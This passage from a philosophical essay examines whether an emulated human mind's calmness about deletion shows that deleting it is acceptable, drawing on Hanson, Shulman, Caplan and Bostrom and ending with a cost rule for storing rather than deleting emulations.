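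However, the operator would type the same command to delete the only copy as to delete a duplicate. Suppose two synchronised Noras run in different cities, and each operator, knowing that the other copy exists, deletes his own to save electricity. If they do this simultaneously, each can say that he only removed a duplicate, but Nora is dead. Each should have checked with the other before deleting his copy.

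## Can an emulation's own attitude to being ended settle whether ending it is wrong?

The two operators could also have asked Nora. If she had said she didn't mind stopping, many people would feel that this settled the matter, since we usually give great weight to what patients say about their own deaths. But somebody chose to run Nora rather than another emulation, and may have done so partly because of her attitude to death.

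### Which minds would people copy?

Hanson saw this problem early, in *If Uploads Come First*, an article for the magazine Extropy (1994). ("Upload" was his word for an emulation.) He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether there should be more people like her:

1. She will agree to a copy if she thinks its life would be worth living on the wages it could earn. If wages are high enough, the copy can even start out in debt for its computer.
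2. Copies need no childhood or law school, so the supply of lawyers can grow as fast as factories can build computers.
3. Each new copy pushes wages down. She keeps making copies until wages reach the lowest level at which she would still think a copy's life worth living.
4. Lawyers differ in how low that level is. The one who will accept the least goes on copying herself after the others have stopped, so a large share of all contract lawyers end up as copies of her.

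Hanson applies the same reasoning to death. Some copies might earn a lot but would probably run out of money and face "eviction" from their computers. People who think of eviction as death will turn this gamble down. People who think of it as forgetting a party will accept it, and Hanson expects their attitude to become the common one. He doesn't expect selection to favour recklessness, because emulations who copied themselves just for fun would eventually go broke.

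Most emulations could be calm about ending without anyone having changed their mind. Suppose we scan 1,000 people, of whom 990 dread the end of any copy and ten don't mind it. The 990 refuse to make short-lived copies, and each of the ten makes a million. A survey would then find that about 99.99 percent of emulations were calm about ending, whether or not the original ten were right about death.

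Investors might speed the process up. Hanson thought they would lend to capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be most likely to repay. They could also try the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, on an emulation, returning to the same saved state each time until something worked. He didn't advocate this, but he thought somebody would do it if it was effective.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour emulations who are not only calm about being ended but ready to sacrifice themselves for their group's aims. He calls a group of related emulations like this a superorganism. Such a group could save an emulation's state when she is working best, start a copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards, so that nobody worked while tired. Shulman thinks this might multiply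 output several times over. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best pupils and delete the rest. Emulations who cared about their own survival would object to all of this, but in a competitive market the superorganisms could outbid those emulations for the computers they needed to stay alive.

Shulman describes two sorts of people who might accept deletion. Some agree with Parfit about identity, so they might think deletion no worse than a forgotten night out. This view is fairly common. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive Parfit's replica machine, and slightly fewer thought that he would die. Others might believe that deletion is death and accept it anyway, as a soldier accepts it for her country. Shulman suggests that such a soldier might do so "a hundred million times"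 if other copies could take up her projects. She would go to her deletion as willingly as Parfit's followers while believing that she was giving up her life, so an emulation's willingness to be deleted doesn't even show that it thinks nothing is lost.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that the market wouldn't need this much devotion. An emulation could agree, before anyone copied her, that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay its way, and ordinary contracts and property rights would enforce the agreement. He also pointed out that a group that relied on brief copies of one mind would lose many of the skills that workers pick up in different jobs. He still expected some selection for people who "peacefully accept such deals", though less than Shulman did.

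Their forecasts may well be wrong. Hanson assumed that artificial intelligence would be harder to build than emulations, but software can already draft contracts, while nobody can emulate a human brain. Governments might also ban or ration copying. But the problem would arise even in a single company that ran only six emulations and chose which of them to copy.

### What does calm show?

Slate Star Codex's review of Hanson's *The Age of Em* says it is "almost irrelevant" whether deleting a copy is really death, because the emulations who think it isn't will be the ones who volunteer. That is right as a prediction of what emulations will do, but this selection also means that an emulation's volunteering tells us very little about whether we should delete her.

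Suppose you think it equally likely that ending a spur is a serious loss or a trivial one, and you ask an emulation whom nobody has selected for calmness. If 80 percent of emulations like her would be calm about a trivial loss and 20 percent about a serious one, her calm should raise your confidence that the loss is trivial from 50 to 80 percent. Suppose instead that you ask an emulation whose owners have copied only calm minds for many generations. If 99.9 percent of emulations like her would be calm about a trivial loss and 99 percent about a serious one, her calm should raise your confidence from 50 percent to only slightly more than 50 percent.

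The commenter who discounted his own fear because evolution had bred him to feel it would also have to discount an emulation's calm, because a market had bred her to feel it. Hanson, in *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, says that short-lived copies will take the calmer attitude "because it helps them get along". If emulations are relaxed about death because relaxed emulations get the work, their calm doesn't support the inflation claim by showing that humans make too much fuss about dying. Nor have they discovered anything we could learn from them, though a reviewer in IEET's *Paradiso and Inferno in Robin Hanson's 'The Age of EM'* would like to import their attitude into the present.

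An emulation may still have good reasons to be calm, and we can assess those reasons regardless of what produced her. If a spur says the other Nora will finish their memoir, anyone can check whether the other Nora has the notes and the time.

Selection also makes some testimony more informative. With the figures above, one emulation in 1,000 would object to a trivial loss and one in 100 to a serious one, so an objection should raise your confidence that the loss is serious from 50 to about 91 percent. An operator who dismissed the objector as a faulty copy because all the others were content would be discarding his best evidence. Something similar may be true of people. Evolution has made humans afraid of death, so we learn more from a ninety-year-old who has thought about dying and is at peace with it than from someone who is frightened.

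### Does wanting to live show that a life is worth living?

Hanson's forecast is often called Malthusian. According to Econlib, Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. In an online discussion of "Malthusian copying", the mathematician Stuart Armstrong said he would go to great lengths to avoid a future with so much death and so little choice. Hanson replied that Armstrong apparently thought most animals, and most humans in history, had led lives not worth living. He suspected that Armstrong really wanted people like himself to stay in charge.

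Armstrong denied both charges. He said he wished those past lives had been better, not that there had been more of them. He also said he would happily accept a world without mathematicians, men, academics or any copy of himself if that would prevent the Malthusian one.

Hanson also argued that any competitive future contains a great deal of "death" if we use the word broadly enough, but that this doesn't mean individuals will often be terrified. He is right that calm benefits an emulation by sparing her dread. But death can be bad for her even if she doesn't dread it, just as it was bad for the sedated man to sleep through his sister's wedding.

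Another participant pressed Hanson to compare his scenario with life now. He answered that it would add trillions of emulations with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that this sounded good to him. He later rated several possible futures for Bryan Caplan, who published the ratings on Econlib (2016). On a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the age of emulations. If biological humans died out a year after that age began, he would still give it 4.9. Caplan was appalled, and said that even an infinite population of emulations couldn't make up for the extinction of mankind. Hanson protested that a drop of 0.1 is a huge harm when the total is huge. On his scale, though, that harm is only a thirtieth of the 3-point gain from reaching the age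 of emulations.

The answer then depends on whether the emulations' lives really are worth living. Suppose a trillion emulations have lives worth 0.1 each, and ten billion humans have lives worth 5 each. The emulations' lives add up to 100 billion and the humans' to 50 billion, so someone who cares only about the total should prefer the emulations. But if the emulations overrate their lives by just 0.2, each life is really worth −0.1, and their total is −100 billion. Selection for low wages would produce lives that are barely worth living, and a small error in valuing such lives can change whether they are worth living at all.

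In the same discussion, one participant suggested that people show that they find their lives worth living by staying alive. Another knew several people who did not find their lives worth living but stayed alive to make the world better. A third had no wish to die and was looking forward to a holiday, but couldn't see why anyone would create a second person to live the same life. These attitudes are consistent. Someone halfway through a dull film may want to see how it ends without recommending it to a friend. So an emulation may be right to want to continue even if it was a mistake to create her.

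In a separate discussion, one defender of Hanson said that wanting to live is at least some evidence of a good life. A sceptic asked what would count as evidence against. The sceptic argued that once copying begins, emulations who want more copies will multiply however miserable they are, so nobody should expect to see a population that wants to stop. The sceptic is right that the wish to live is very weak evidence by itself, but goes a little too far, because slow speeds, pleas for changes to the work, or signs that owners did all the copying would be some evidence of how good the emulations' lives are.

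The Slate Star Codex review describes another way an emulation could misjudge her life. An employer lets one Nora take a holiday every day. Each morning he makes a thousand copies of her, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. On any day, 1,000 of the 1,001 Noras are at work, but each remembers almost nothing except holidays. If we asked a working copy to rate her life out of seven, she would probably give a high score sincerely. But she would be rating years that all thousand copies share, and the employer added only a day of work to her life by copying her.

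According to *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson tells readers who study such descendants closely and still want to disown them, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong." He sees his main job as prediction. Armstrong did not dispute that the predictions were useful, but thought Hanson sometimes made the default outcome sound more attractive than it was.

### Caplan's objections

Caplan thinks Hanson has misjudged who would live in this world and how their owners would treat them. He asked on Econlib why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He also asked why owners wouldn't motivate emulations with threats of pain and sudden death.

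Hanson argued in his book that employers in advanced industries rarely use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if employers used it. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, worked in fear of execution and produced a bomb quickly.

In a further exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson said he had never ruled out slavery but saw no good reason to expect most emulations to be slaves. He argued that slaves have rarely been outstanding workers and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour. He thought the best comparison was with the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates with torture. Caplan answered that torture would make even those people more productive if they weren't free to leave. He added that owners of ordinary slaves waste many punishments because they can't tell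 what each slave is capable of. He argued that owners of emulations would know exactly how much to demand, because most emulations would descend from a few well-studied people.

Caplan's two objections partly undermine each other. An owner who can copy someone who loves the work has little reason to terrorise her, and Caplan expects emulations to be docile. His second objection is strongest where an owner has stolen a copy of someone unsuited to the work. Hanson described this danger in 1994, writing that an emulation who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves".

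If Caplan is even partly right, we have another reason to distrust what an emulation says about her own death, because a frightened worker may claim to be content. Hanson's 1994 article mentions that emulations might have more conscious control over their faces than we do, and that torture would leave no physical trace. The Slate Star Codex review adds that an employer might control an emulation's sense of reward directly, which the reviewer considers worse than slavery. An emulation made to feel a surge of joy whenever she agreed to be deleted would agree sincerely and without fear, but her agreement would not be evidence that deleting her was acceptable.

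### Agreeing before the copying

Hanson's suggestion that people agree to terms before copying avoids some of these problems. For example, Nora might agree at noon, without anyone threatening her or altering her mind, to make a spur that will fill in her tax return and stop at one o'clock. But at five to one, the spur might say that she has changed her mind and would like to live.

There are some reasons to hold the spur to the agreement. She remembers making it, and she would not exist if Nora had refused the terms. If spurs could always back out, people would make fewer of them, and some pleasant and useful hours would never be lived.

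But owing one's existence to a condition doesn't make the condition binding. Parents who decided to have a son only on the understanding that he would die at eighteen would have no right to kill him then. The son never agreed to this, whereas the spur remembers agreeing. Even so, a patient who signed a consent form an hour ago can still refuse the operation.

Nora was also in a different position when she agreed. At noon she could look forward to two futures, and in one of them she had the afternoon free. At five to one the spur knows which future is hers. The spur is like someone whose name has come out of Broome's sealed box. The Slate Star Codex review describes a pension scheme that works the same way. Thousands of copies pool their savings, and at retirement all but one, chosen at random, disappear. Each copy might sensibly sign up at thirty, but it doesn't follow that the scheme may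 delete those who object when they lose the draw.

So advance consent probably justifies making the spur and gives her a reason not to resist deletion, but it doesn't give anyone the right to delete her against her will. The employer would naturally respond by copying only people whose spurs never object. That would remove the complaints, but it would bring back the problem that the spurs are calm because they were selected to be.

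Someone could also design an emulation to consent to being ended. Shulman points out that an emulation who cares about all her future copies would want them to care about one another, so she might train them to accept sacrifice. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask whether it is wrong to engineer a new mind's preferences so that it will consent to an arrangement that protects the rights and privileges of humans. Their question is not about consent to deletion. They give two reasons why this may be less objectionable than engineering a child. A programmer has to give a machine some preferences, so there may be no default to respect. A designer might also build a machine whose preferences don't conflict with anything deeper in its mind.

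Neither reason applies well to emulations. Nora does have a default, which is whatever the retired engineer wanted on the day of her scan. Her mind is also a human one, with old habits and fears that nobody designed. An employer who edited her to welcome deletion would be overruling what a particular woman wanted, and parts of her might still resist.

### Protections that don't depend on attitude

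In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* gives his example that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, the same cruel impulse is present when someone pinches an emulated mouse's tail. We learn more from this about the person pinching than about whether the emulated mouse feels anything. But comparing an emulation with the original animal has an advantage over asking for its consent, because the comparison works for creatures that can't consent, and selecting for docile mice wouldn't weaken it.

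Early human emulations might need such protection most. Hanson expected them to go mad or attempt suicide if they got important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. Sandberg warns in Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* that "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses."

The analogy helps less with copies, because mice don't have synchronised duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom defend a related principle, which Bostrom had earlier proposed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. They also foresee huge numbers of digital minds that are mentally adult and could live for a very long time, but last only briefly because newer versions replace them. They argue that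 if dying young is a great deprivation for someone who could have lived long, these minds may have an especially strong claim to the resources they need to live longer, or to some other compensation.

Meeting all such claims could be ruinous, because anyone could create more claimants at will. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limiting reproduction, for example with quotas, or requiring creators to post a bond to cover the needs of any mind they make. They don't discuss storing minds instead of deleting them, but a bond could easily pay for that too. Storage is attractive when people disagree about whether deleting a mind would kill it, because a stored mind can be restarted if it turns out that deletion would have been death.

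### When is a mind worth storing?

Suppose an operator needs the computer that runs Nora and has to choose between deleting her and storing her. Let p be the chance that deletion would be a serious loss, L the size of that loss, and c the cost of storage. Deleting her loses p × L on average, so he should store her if

p × L > c

We can compare the two sides by measuring both in years of good life. Hanson assumed in a 1994 article that a brain model needs 10¹⁵ bits of memory, which is 125 terabytes. If storage costs $10 per terabyte a year, keeping Nora for forty years costs $50,000. If a hospital could use that money to give a patient one more good year, c is 1. Nora has ten good years ahead of her, so L is 10. The values of p below are illustrative.

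| Mind | Chance of a serious loss (p) | Loss in good years (L) | p × L | Cost (c) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised duplicate | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | Delete |
| Hour-old spur | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | Store |
| Only copy | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | Store |

The weight the operator gives to Nora's attitude can change whether he deletes her. If the only copy cheerfully told him that she didn't mind stopping, and he took this as strong evidence, he might lower p from 0.9 to 0.05. Then p × L would be 0.5 and he would delete her. But if her cheerfulness came from selection, he should have kept p near 0.9 and stored her.

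The rule gives an odd result for duplicates if someone thinks that two synchronised copies have two experiences. That person might put p at 0.3, which makes p × L equal to 3, so under the rule, they should store the duplicate. But the duplicate's file would be identical to a backup of the Nora who is still running, so one file would serve for both and spending a second $50,000 would gain nothing.

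The rule also assumes that somebody will eventually restart the stored mind. If there is only a 1 in 10 chance of this, storing the only copy of Nora saves 0.9 good years on average and loses 1, so the operator should delete her after all. But an operator who can influence that chance shouldn't treat it as fixed. He could set aside money for restarting her, and never having intended to wake her up would be a poor excuse for deleting her.

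Large numbers also cause problems. If Nora made a spur for every working hour, she would make about 2,000 a year, and storing each of them for forty years would cost $100 million. Saving only the differences between each spur and Nora would presumably be much cheaper, but the stored minds would eventually take resources from people who are awake. And if an emulation could live for a million good years, even a 1 in 10,000 chance that her deletion mattered would make p × L equal to 100. The operator would then have to store almost anything that might conceivably be a mind. Few people would let such a tiny probability, little more than a guess, decide how they spend their money.

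A Kantian would object to assigning L any number, because no amount of hospital treatment is equivalent to a person's dignity. She might still welcome storage, because it keeps the person available. But she could not use the rule to work out when she may stop paying for it.

Finally, storage can harm the person it is meant to protect. Hanson thought emulations might be so afraid of pirates that they would prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in. If someone stole Nora's file, she could wake up as a slave, and the formula leaves this out because it counts only what deletion would lose. If she read about thefts from the operator's company, she might ask him to delete her for this reason, whether she was calm about death or dreaded it. An operator who stored her anyway would need to explain why he was a better judge than Nora of which risks she should run.
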